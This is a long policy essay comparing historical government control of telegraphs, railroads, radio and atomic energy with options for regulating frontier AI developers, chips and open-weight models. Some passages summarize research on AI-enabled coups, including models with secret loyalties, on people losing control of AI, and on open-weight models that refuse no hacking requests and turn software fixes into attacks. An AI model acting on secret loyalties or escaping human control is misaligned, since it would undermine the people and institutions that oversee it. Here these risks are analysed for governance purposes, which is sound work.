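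An early draft of the June 2 order would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. The final version asked developers to submit their strongest models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly created no licensing or approval requirement. Yet later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without prior approval (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

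In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, and this task force told developers to report incidents.

In December the task force and the companies agreed that by December 31 each company would hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls. Each is to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and because the companies' promises are voluntary, they could not carry a stated penalty.

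Voluntary steps can still be hard to refuse. One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is also the Pentagon official who insisted after Judge Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps." The steel companies won because Truman had signed an order that a court could overturn. A developer that voluntarily delays its own product loses that protection because it has no order to challenge.

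### The forecast of soft nationalization

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that national security concerns would push the US government into soft nationalization of AI developers, one measure at a time. They considered full nationalization a last resort, because the companies were so large and Americans generally favored private competition.

The prediction has held up well on ownership. Control came sooner than in the forecast's illustrative scenarios, the earliest of which was set in 2027. It was expected to grow steadily as the dangers became clearer, but it has moved back and forth. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules, then introduced voluntary reviews, and lifted the export ban within weeks. The two harshest measures applied to a single company already in a dispute with the government, which looks at least partly like a political conflict. The forecast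 was also broad enough that almost any measure short of a takeover would have fit it.

The Cairo Review predicts that the government will first demand information, then attach conditions to releases, and then draw developers into classified work. A formal takeover would come only after those steps fail or a crisis occurs. Events have not followed that order, since the military was using Claude in classified systems before the government had any regular way to review new models.

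Critics of the 2024 forecast think it gives too much weight to legal and financial obstacles, because a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around them. Wilson's takeover of the railroads offers some support for this, since Congress set the terms of compensation within three months. *Youngstown* and the price of a company like Anthropic are serious obstacles for a president acting alone, but a determined Congress could authorize a takeover by statute and borrow the money to pay for it.

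## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Thirteen measures from the earlier cases, in order of date, show how differently governments treated owners.

| Measure | Who had financed the technology | Trigger | What owners lost | What they kept | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraphs, 1870 | Private investors | High charges and poor coverage | The whole business | Nothing | Twenty years' profits | Over a century |
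| US railroad rates, from 1887 | Private investors, with public land and loans | Unequal rates and secret rebates | Freedom to set rates and favor customers | Property and limited profits | None | Mostly until 1980 |
| US electricity rates, from 1907 | Private investors | Price wars and the threat of city ownership | Freedom to set prices | Property, territory and a limited return | None | Largely still in force |
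| British telephones, 1911 | Private investors | Expiry of the license | The whole business | Nothing | Value of the used equipment, land and buildings | 73 years |
| Anglo-Persian Oil, 1914 | Private investors | The navy's need for oil | Majority of the votes | Their shares and daily management | New capital for the company | 73 years |
| US aircraft patents, 1917 | Inventors and manufacturers | Preparation for war | Power to refuse rivals | Their businesses | Capped royalties | 58 years |
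| US railroad takeover, 1917 | Private investors, with public land and loans | Wartime congestion | Control | Title | Yearly rent | 26 months |
| German chemical patents in the US, 1917–18 | German companies | War | Existing American patents | Patents at home and the right to seek new ones | No right to any | Until the patents expired |
| US radio, 1927 | Private broadcasters | Interference | Claims to frequencies | Transmitters and profits | None | Still in force |
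| US atomic energy, 1946 | Federal government | The atomic bomb | Fissionable material, some patents and the right to own production plants | Mines and other uses of their inventions | Small settlements | 8 years for reactors, 18 for fuel |
| British railways, 1947 | Private investors | A Labour government's program | The whole business | Nothing | Government stock based on share prices | Until the 1990s |
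| US steel mills, 1952 | Private investors | A strike in wartime | Control | Title | None settled | Under eight weeks |
| AT&T's patents, 1956 | AT&T, from telephone revenue | An antitrust suit | Power to refuse licenses | Its monopoly and factories | Nothing for old patents, royalties for new ones | Until the 1984 breakup |

### Payment for property and for control

When governments only limited what owners could do, they paid railroads, electric companies and broadcasters nothing for the powers they lost, though the electric companies got protected territories in return. This roughly matches what one might expect, which is that investors would be paid for their buildings and machines but not for lost control or the profits they hoped to make.

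The takeovers don't fit nearly as well. The telegraph companies received twenty years' profits. British railway shareholders received stock based on recent share prices, which already reflected the profits investors expected. After President Wilson took over the American railroads, Congress paid their owners rent for the loss of control alone, based on unusually good years. Only the National Telephone Company received no more than the value of its physical property.

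The owners' alternatives to a sale better explain the amounts paid. The telegraph companies could have carried on without selling, and the government wanted a deal before an election. The telephone company could not lawfully have run its exchanges after 1911, and Fermi and his colleagues had no other buyer for their patent. Legal rules also mattered. The American cases are similar partly because they fall under the same constitutional rule, whereas Parliament was free to pay less than it did.

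### War, ideas and oil prices

War or preparation for it triggered six of the thirteen measures, but war often gave an opening to people who already had a plan. Burleson had wanted public control of the telephones for five years before he got to run them during the war, and the Navy had a similar ambition for radio. Scandal mattered less, although railroad rebates and the collapse of Insull's electricity group helped produce laws.

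Toninelli (2008), in *From private to public to private again*, describes a similar mix of motives in Europe. In the 1930s, governments nationalized companies mostly to rescue them. After 1945, their reasons included ideology and plans for full employment and reconstruction. The Austrian state took over former German property partly to keep it from the Allied powers, and came to own the country's three leading banks and a fifth of its industry.

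Millward argues in *Private and Public Enterprise in Europe* that historians have exaggerated the role of ideology in energy, transport and telecommunications, and that economic and technological factors mattered more. Yet the main waves of nationalization in France, Austria, Britain and the Netherlands came under left-wing governments. Both can be true if the nature of an industry affected whether it was a candidate for nationalization, and the party in power affected when it was nationalized.

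Valuable assets also tempt governments. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments around the world were more likely to nationalize oil between 1960 and 2006 when prices were high and political institutions were weak. The result held when they compared each country with itself in other years, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain it. Their data also include years in which governments left oil companies alone, which is an advantage over any list of takeovers. Their VoxEU summary of an earlier version covers 73 nationalizations up to 2002.

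Private companies usually run oilfields more efficiently than governments do. Governments sometimes seize fields anyway, instead of raising taxes, because they enforce their own agreements and can break them when the immediate gain is large enough.

Suppose a field earns $1 billion in a normal year and the state takes half in tax. Under state management, it would earn only $400 million. If the state seized the field, it would gain the company's $500 million share of this year's profit but lose $100 million in each later year. If the state discounts future income at 10 percent a year, those losses are worth $1 billion today, so seizure does not pay. In a boom year when the field earns $5 billion, the immediate gain is $2.5 billion, so seizure pays even if prices return to normal the next year.

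These results may not apply far beyond oil, because oil fields cannot move and the companies in the study were foreign. The many takeovers of the 1970s were also not independent decisions, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests. Mahdavi (2014) found that states were more likely to create national oil companies after other countries had nationalized, when the risk of international retaliation was lower.

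### Acting early or waiting

Early action saved governments money when it settled the terms before an asset became valuable. In 1927, six years after regular broadcasting began, Congress cancelled claims to frequencies without paying the holders. Ninety years later, the FCC paid television stations about $10 billion to give up or change channels.

The British government saved money on telephones by waiting for the company's license to run out. It eventually paid about half of what the telegraph formula would have produced. In both industries, an early limit on the owners' rights mattered more than when the state used it.

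Early terms can also be badly chosen, because nobody yet knows how people will use the technology. The medical exemption in the 1946 atomic energy law, for example, left patients without the protection of compulsory licenses.

A state that takes over assets at a low price can lose the country money if investors become more cautious as a result. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, examined all the major oil companies' assets that started production between 1974 and 1999. Investment, production and tax payments came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. Delay can protect a company because a government that expects more revenue later has more to lose by seizing the field now.

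To test whether weak institutions caused the delay, Paltseva and colleagues extended the data back to 1960, when the threat of military force still made expropriation impractical. Expropriation later became easier as the oil industry changed, and they used this shift to support a causal interpretation. A two-year delay is fairly modest for a field that may produce for decades. But the study covers only assets that started production, not projects that companies abandoned, so the full effect could be larger.

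### Why governments loosened control

Governments later ended or relaxed most of the thirteen measures, for different reasons. Congress had promised from the start to return the railroads after the First World War. By 1980 trucks had given many shippers an alternative, which weakened the case for controlling railroad rates. Eisenhower wanted private companies to develop civilian nuclear reactors.

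State ownership declined in many other industries too. Megginson and Netter (2001), in *From State to Market*, estimate that state-owned companies' share of world output fell from more than 10 percent in 1979 to less than 6 percent about two decades later. Governments had raised over $1 trillion from sales by the end of 1999. They sold partly for the money, which could reduce a deficit without higher taxes or spending cuts.

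Party politics explains only part of the change. *Disentangling liberalization and privatization policies*, by Belloc, Nicita and Sepe, covers six network industries in 30 OECD countries from 1975 to 2007. It finds that left-wing and right-wing governments both opened markets and sold state companies.

The decline of state ownership does not prove that private ownership is better. As Megginson and Netter point out, supporters of state ownership could have claimed victory 25 years earlier, when it was spreading. Chang, Hevia and Loayza (2018) model how countries rich in natural resources alternate between state and private ownership. In their model, state ownership spreads income more equally but gives people less reason to work hard, and a change in commodity prices can alter which effect matters more. The model is specific to natural resources, but Britain's return to publicly run passenger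 trains shows that reversals happen in other industries too.

Some governments sold their shares but kept a veto. Megginson and Netter report that about 90 percent of British privatizations through share offerings included such a veto, called a golden share, like the one the US government holds in U.S. Steel. Governments almost never used golden shares to stop takeovers, but the fall in state ownership overstates how much control they gave up.

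### How well state owners perform

Megginson and Netter conclude that private companies are more efficient and profitable than comparable state companies. One of the better studies in their survey followed 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983. It estimated that full privatization would raise productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year in the long run, while partial privatization had little effect. The study covers only one industry and assumes that state airlines were trying to minimize costs, though some may have had other goals.

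Most such comparisons have a selection problem. Governments often take over companies that are already failing, which makes state ownership look worse. They may also sell the healthiest companies first, which makes privatization look better.

A study by Stacey Kole and Harold Mulherin largely avoids the first difficulty. During the Second World War, the US government took over German and Japanese shareholdings in 17 American companies because of who owned them. It held between 35 and 100 percent of the common stock, for up to 23 years. Kole and Mulherin found no significant difference in performance between these companies and private competitors. However, they could compare only five of the companies, and the government was a mostly passive owner that eventually sold its shares. The result suggests that state ownership need not harm a company in a competitive market, but it is little evidence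 of what happens when a government wants to direct what the company does.

Higher profits can also come at the expense of workers or consumers. A study of 218 privatized Mexican companies found that their operating profitability rose by 24 percentage points while employment fell by half. It attributed 5 percent of the improvement to higher prices, 31 percent to transfers from laid-off workers and 64 percent to productivity. Few studies in the survey examined what happened to consumers, who may pay more when a private owner takes over a monopoly.

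Mühlenkamp's *From State to Market Revisited* (2013) argues that profit is a poor measure for public companies, because a public monopoly may deliberately charge less than it could. He compares surveys that together cover about 250 studies, mostly from developed countries. The surveys include a broad one by Belén Villalonga, one by Johan Willner limited to productivity and costs, and one by Mary Shirley and Patrick Walsh that separates markets by how competitive they are.

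| Survey | Studies | Private companies better | No clear difference | Public companies better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalonga, all measures | 153 | 104 | 35 | 14 |
| Willner, productivity and costs | 68 | 21 | 26 | 21 |
| Shirley and Walsh, full competition | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Shirley and Walsh, no competition | 16 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The advantage of private ownership disappears in Willner's survey and is much smaller where companies have no competitors. Counting studies is crude because a small, weak study counts as much as a large, careful one, and the surveys share many of the same studies. But the counts show that the general case for private ownership is weakest for monopolies, which include many of the railroads, wires and telephone networks that governments took over or regulated.

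### When a contract is not enough

A government that wants control over a service can also hire a private company to provide it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the choice between hiring a company and owning the facility. It assumes that no contract can cover everything that might happen, and that whoever owns the facility decides what the contract leaves open.

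Suppose the owner of a private prison can save $3 million by hiring less qualified guards, and working out the plan takes effort worth $1 million. The extra violence would do $2.5 million of harm that the contract does not cover. The owner would gain $2 million, but society would be $500,000 worse off. A public manager would need the government's approval for the same plan. The savings exceed the harm by $500,000, and in the model the manager could bargain for at most half of that, which is too little to justify the $1 million of effort.

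Public managers also have less reason to pursue good ideas. Suppose an improvement requires $1 million of effort and brings a net benefit of $2.5 million. A private owner who can bargain for half the benefit receives $1.25 million and goes ahead. A public manager may receive much less, because the government can replace the manager and still use part of the idea.

Public ownership therefore works best when innovation matters little and cost-cutting would do serious harm that a contract cannot prevent. Hart and colleagues think private companies should usually make weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and benefits greatly from better designs. They would keep the armed forces and nuclear weapons public. A private owner of the nuclear stockpile could demand a huge payment in an emergency. The government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would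 have to wait for a private company to clearly breach its contract, and by then it might be too late.

The model deals with services that the government buys, so it applies less directly to products that companies sell to the public. It also assumes that officials serve the public interest. The evidence from prisons is thin. In a Tennessee comparison, a private prison recorded 214 injuries over 15 months, while two state prisons recorded 21 and 51, but the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

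### Technologies that stayed private

Automobiles, computers, the commercial internet and genetic engineering are missing from the table of cases because they transformed life under mostly private ownership.

Public funding does not explain why governments took control of some technologies and not others. The US military paid for much early computing and for the network that led to the internet, yet in 1995 the government left the internet's main long-distance lines to private companies. Danger alone does not explain it either. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Congress passed the first major federal car safety law in 1966. In the 1970s some biologists feared that genetically altered microbes might spread disease, but the federal research guidelines of 1976 bound only institutions that received federal money.

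A better explanation is that customers could usually choose between several carmakers or computer companies, whereas a farm town often had one railroad. Cars did need a shared network, and governments built and owned most of the roads. Atomic energy was different because a private owner of enough plutonium might have been able to destroy a city.

IBM does not fit this explanation well. It dominated the computer market for decades, but the government did not buy it or regulate its prices like a utility's. The government brought antitrust cases instead, and dropped the last big one in 1982 after 13 years.

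Governments also intervened in privately owned industries. The US government stopped civilian car production in 1942 so that factories could make weapons, and it owned most of General Motors for a time after the company's bankruptcy in 2009. Companies need official approval to sell genetically engineered medicines. These examples suggest that governments often control a dangerous use or a shared network and leave the rest of an industry private. But with so few technologies to compare, it is easy to find an explanation that fits them all.

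The four examples are also famous because they succeeded. A fairer list would include leaded gasoline. Private companies introduced it in the 1920s, and it harmed children's brains for decades before the United States banned it for ordinary road vehicles in 1996.

Defenders of light regulation rely heavily on the example of the internet. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, argue that consumers and entrepreneurs found better uses for it than officials would have. They recall headlines declaring that Yahoo had won the search wars and asking whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A government that had invested in either as a national champion would have had a reason to protect it from Google or Facebook. This is a good argument against choosing a winner early, but not against rules that apply to every company.

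The R Street Institute adds that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. This is a useful warning against treating each new technology as unprecedented. But some of those calls were justified, as in the case of railroad rebates, so we cannot judge a new one by how common they are.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) gives a more critical account of the internet's later history. It agrees that open standards and networks helped Google and Facebook challenge older companies, but argues that once dominant, the big platforms built closed systems, favored their own products and left the public to deal with lost privacy, misinformation and harm to children. The essay does not estimate these harms or compare them with the benefits, so it cannot show that stricter rules would have been better overall.

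The telephone and cable industries are a difficult example for both sides. In 1996 Congress let companies in each industry enter the other's market and told the FCC to remove obstacles to competition. The agency completed more than 100 rulemakings and other actions, but much of the old AT&T recombined through mergers, and a few companies bought most local cable systems. Brookings concludes that competition needs constant supervision, though one could also conclude that the supervision failed.

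The early internet was a product of regulated telephone networks as well as light regulation. Many households first went online through dial-up companies that did not own the telephone lines they used. The telephone companies that owned those lines had a legal duty to carry the calls.

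## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Governments found it easiest to control technologies that depended on something scarce, came from a few suppliers and could not leave the country. Frontier AI only partly fits this description. Few companies can make the chips it needs, but several compete to sell the models, new versions appear every few months, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

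### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Developers need huge numbers of specialized chips, both to train a frontier model and to run it for customers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the makers of these chips with the makers of nuclear equipment. Each type of sensitive equipment that the main nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells machines for printing the most advanced chips.

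Governments could use this scarcity to enforce their rules by refusing chips to any developer that rejects them. The United States already decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China. Unlike enriched uranium, which keeps for centuries, chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that cannot buy new ones falls steadily behind.

Small leaks also matter less for chips than for uranium. International inspectors assume that 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, may be enough for a bomb. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, while the largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands.

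The comparison fails once a model exists, because copying its weights costs almost nothing. In July 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after introducing its Kimi K3 model because it had run out of computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The shortage of chips limited what Moonshot could sell, but the company still planned to publish the weights within days so that other organizations could run the model on their own machines.

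Control over large data centers also becomes less effective over time at limiting access to any given level of AI ability. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year or less before. Belfield assumes that each advance will keep requiring much more computing power, but concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the argument. Governments can therefore use chip controls to determine who reaches the frontier first and who can serve millions of customers, but not to stop last year's abilities from spreading.

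### How much competition there is

Lawmakers justified controls on grain elevators and electric companies partly by arguing that customers had no other supplier. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts only four substantial suppliers of closed models, whose weights stay private. But the suppliers' models are close in quality. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for leading models from OpenAI and Google.

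Customers can also choose on price. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. In March 2023, OpenAI had charged $30 and $60 for GPT-4, a far weaker model. It is harder to say how much the cost of a finished task has fallen, because newer models often use more tokens to work through a problem. Even so, these prices do not justify a commission to hold them down.

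Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. To measure how far such models trail, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each one's score and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking and other cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

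| What was compared | Source | Date | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, best model from any country | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Overall ability, best American model | Raschka | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Overall ability, average since January | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills | AISI | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

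The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. On the index that Willison quotes, however, Kimi outscored several leading closed models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer.

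A gap of a few months is a serious problem for a regulator. A license can require a developer to make its model refuse dangerous requests, but nobody can enforce that on a downloaded copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that evaluators set. Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. According to Epoch AI, the attacks cost roughly $1,000 for each of the six browser releases targeted.

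In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this warning to mean that governments can no longer reserve these abilities for well-meaning users. The title goes a little too far, because a temporary restriction can still help. If Anthropic holds back a dangerous model and attackers get something similar six months later, companies have had six months to repair their software. They have to use that time, because the restriction will not protect them afterward.

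### Laws that take longer than models

According to Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached its score on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.1 surpassed it 84 days later, on September 1. By December 3, Fable 5.2 was in the lead. Congress took 19 years after the Interstate Commerce Act to give the railroad commission real power over rates, and six years passed between the first regular radio broadcasts and the Radio Act. At one new version every 84 days, there would be more than 80 versions in the first period and about 27 in the second.

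The comparison is a little unfair, because a good law does not need rewriting for every product. The "public interest" standard of 1927 still governs broadcasters, though they now use technology that did not exist when Congress adopted it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the Atomic Energy Commission add newly discovered materials to the list it controlled. Congress passed that Act only a year after Hiroshima, which shows that it can legislate quickly when it is frightened.

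Procedures are harder to carry over. If Congress applied the 1946 Act's 90-day wait for new uses of atomic energy to each AI model, the wait would be longer than the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Many rules use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models need scrutiny. Belfield explains that this is a stand-in for danger, since developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The threshold is supposed to rise over time so that it covers only a few leading models. But if methods improve, a developer can match last year's most dangerous model with less computing and stay below the threshold. A regulator would need the power to lower the threshold or to include a model below it based on test results.

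### What can move abroad

A railroad cannot move abroad, and most radio stations could not do so without losing their listeners. But after John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, lost his broadcasting license in 1931, he built a more powerful station just across the Mexican border. He kept reaching Americans until Mexico shut the station down in 1941, after the two countries had agreed on how to share frequencies.

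An AI developer could serve Americans from abroad more easily than Brinkley did, but moving its whole business would be hard. Researchers can move in weeks and model weights in hours, although export and secrecy laws might limit what the researchers could share in a new job. Data centers take much longer to replace, and a developer might need American permission to fill new ones with Nvidia chips. Threats to leave over a licensing law therefore deserve some skepticism, at least while the chips remain scarce.

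Foreign competitors are a greater obstacle to a takeover than emigration. When President Wilson took over the American railroads, no foreign railroad could take their customers. If a takeover set the leading American developers back by more than three months, the best Chinese open-weight model could catch up at its present pace. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they can learn from the answers of American models, but counting on that would be reckless.

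Customers also respond to the risk of losing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a strategic asset and examines how willing governments are to withdraw it from countries without a leading developer. The June export order on Fable 5 gave foreign users an example of this risk. The Cairo Review argues that each such intervention makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive. A foreign bank that runs downloaded weights on its own machines does not depend on Washington for continued access.

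Rival governments would react as well. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international agency. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other. China would probably see an American takeover of AI developers as a similar attempt, even if the American government meant it as a safety measure.

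Secrecy would not guarantee a lasting lead either. In another work that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that rivals would stay close behind even if AI developers were as secretive as the project's Los Alamos laboratory.

### Running a model and judging one

Governments that took over a complicated business usually kept the people who already ran it. Railroad managers stayed when the US government took control of the railroads in 1917, and Union Carbide ran a uranium plant for the Atomic Energy Commission. A government could also keep an AI developer's managers, but the developer's researchers would have more choices than railroad managers had. Unless the government took over every developer at once, they could join a competitor the next day. Even if it did, they could go abroad or start something new.

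The ordinary US civil service pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, while Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A publicly owned developer could avoid civil service rules, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did, or a contractor could employ the staff. But many researchers hold shares that they will fully own only if they stay for several years. If the government bought the company and paid for those shares immediately, these researchers would lose one of their main reasons to stay. Delaying the payments, as private buyers often do, could preserve that incentive, but it would not ensure that they worked hard.

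Even Beijing has reason to be careful about nationalizing AI developers. The Cairo Review notes that the Chinese state can put far more pressure on companies than Washington can. But it expresses doubt that a takeover would benefit the state, because a nationalized developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to chips.

Evaluating a model takes fewer people than building one, and governments have shown they can do some of this evaluation. AISI has tested frontier models' cyber skills since 2023 and can compare open models with closed ones in months. The United States did much worse in June. According to the Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business, rather than a government evaluator, alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5. Cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House then appear to have improvised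 a decision.

Amazon may well have been right to raise the alarm, but it is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and develops its own models, so it had interests on both sides. A regulator that depends on such warnings needs enough staff and computing power to check them.

### The case against a single national project

Even a government that could run frontier AI well might become too powerful by doing so. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, considers this danger. It compares several Western developers with a single centralized project, which would probably work closely with the US government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.

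A single project would have some advantages. Western developers would no longer have to hurry or skimp on safety to beat one another. The project could afford better security, and thieves would have fewer systems to attack.

Forethought doubts that these gains would be as large as they look. The government could reduce harmful racing by regulating several developers, and rival developers have reasons to expose flaws in one another's models. The effect on competition with China could go either way. Pooling chips might speed up American research, but bureaucracy might slow it down, and China might respond by centralizing its own efforts. Spies would also try harder to steal the weights of a single project. If the project grew large enough, it might have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies had.

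The effect on power is easier to predict. If the only Western developer worked closely with the government, few outside experts could notice serious misconduct. Competition would no longer push the developer to sell its best models, so the rest of society might have to manage with much weaker ones. A single project could also expect far more of the president's limited attention than each of several companies would get.

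In a 2025 Forethought study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that people who seize power normally need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. Coups fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer willing people. The study describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful abilities. A centralized project makes at least the last two more likely, because fewer outsiders could inspect its models or match their abilities.

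The argument depends on AI that can replace large parts of an army and a civil service, which today's models cannot do. It applies even if the president who starts the project respects the law, because the next president would inherit the project and might not.

Forethought's best guess is that centralization would be bad on balance because of these risks, though it calls the question very uncertain. It mentions safeguards, such as barring the project from political lobbying or letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but asks what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring them. There is no good answer yet, and that should weigh heavily against a single project.

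### Whether private owners are safer

Supporters of public control reply that private owners could abuse the same power. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot be left to oligarchs. The comparison fits poorly with most of what people do with Claude or ChatGPT, but the worry about unaccountable owners is reasonable. A chief executive could also have a model built with secret loyalties.

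Forethought also takes private power seriously. If one company automated its own research, it might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up. The essay suggests outside oversight and cheap access to models nearly as good as the company's best. The company might also have to sell competitors the weights of models made with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. That would limit its lead but create more copies for thieves to steal.

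Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject both private development under light regulation and a national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Their table rates the two options as follows:

| Risk | US national project | Light regulation |
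|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or other malicious users misuse it | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| A harmful regime becomes permanent | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher would prefer an internationally agreed halt to frontier development. Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and their low rating for the risk of misuse under a national project looks optimistic, because Chinese companies are publishing models that refuse almost no requests. But people who disagree with them about extinction can still accept their view that a government monopoly would exchange some risks for others.

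Several private developers seem safer than one public project as long as they compete and the government can restrain all of them. A company that breaks the law faces prosecutors, courts and competitors, while a national project would have no domestic competitor and might have the prosecutors on its side. This advantage would disappear if one company got far ahead, and it would shrink if every developer depended too heavily on the president's goodwill to refuse a request. On this reasoning, the government's pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 matters more than the fact that both are still private.

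### Safeguards from earlier regimes

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that control over frontier AI should stay divided among several partly independent bodies that watch one another, each with its own means of acting. These would include developers, governments as customers, and large investors. Earlier American regimes also divided power, but mostly within the state.

Besides creating independent commissions, Congress gave itself a direct role in atomic energy. The 1946 Act set up a joint committee, which the Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed" about its work, including secret work. The committee gave Congress unusual influence, but it became too keen a promoter of nuclear power to judge its safety well. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, three years after splitting up the Commission over a similar conflict between promotion and safety.

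An AI regulator would need a committee like that, because much of the evidence would be secret. The regulator would also need protection from dismissal by the president, which a statute can no longer fully guarantee. Congress could partly compensate by having one agency test models and another decide on licenses, with neither buying AI for the armed forces or promoting exports. Davidson and his colleagues also propose giving Congress and the courts their own access to powerful AI, so that the executive is not the only branch that has it, a safeguard that earlier regimes did not need.

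Courts have been the most reliable check, but their speed varies. The Supreme Court returned the steel mills in less than eight weeks. Anthropic waited about five months for a ruling against one of the Pentagon's designations, and the government lifted the June export order before any court ruled on it. If a company replaces its best model every three months, a ruling that takes five months may come too late for the model to still be worth selling. An AI law should therefore guarantee a hearing within days of an order to block a model and require officials to give their reasons in writing.

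### A verdict on each instrument

The same instrument can suit data centers, which stay where they are, much better than models.

| Instrument | For models | For chips and data centers |
|---|---|---|
| License | Would work with fast decisions and quick appeals | Would work almost as it stands |
| Duty to serve | Would need an exception for safety | Would work for cloud companies, with rules for shortages |
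| Price control | Would not work | Would rarely help |
| Compulsory license | Would work only as supervised access to a running model | Would achieve little |
| Shareholding | Would work as it stands for sharing profits, but not for safety | The same |
| Temporary seizure | Would need a new law and a short time limit | Would be more practical, with the same legal limits |
| Nationalization | Would not work while strong competitors exist elsewhere | Possible for bankrupt data centers |

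**Licenses** are the most useful precedent. The government could require permission to assemble a very large number of chips, as it does to own a reactor, and inspectors could find the buildings that house them. It would have to license the largest training runs as well as model releases, because a developer can use a model internally, and thieves can steal it, before release. The review also has to be short. In his June order, the president asks developers for up to 30 days before release, which is already more than a third of the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Licenses would not stop people from downloading the weights of foreign models, so the government would also have to pay for defenses such as faster software repairs.

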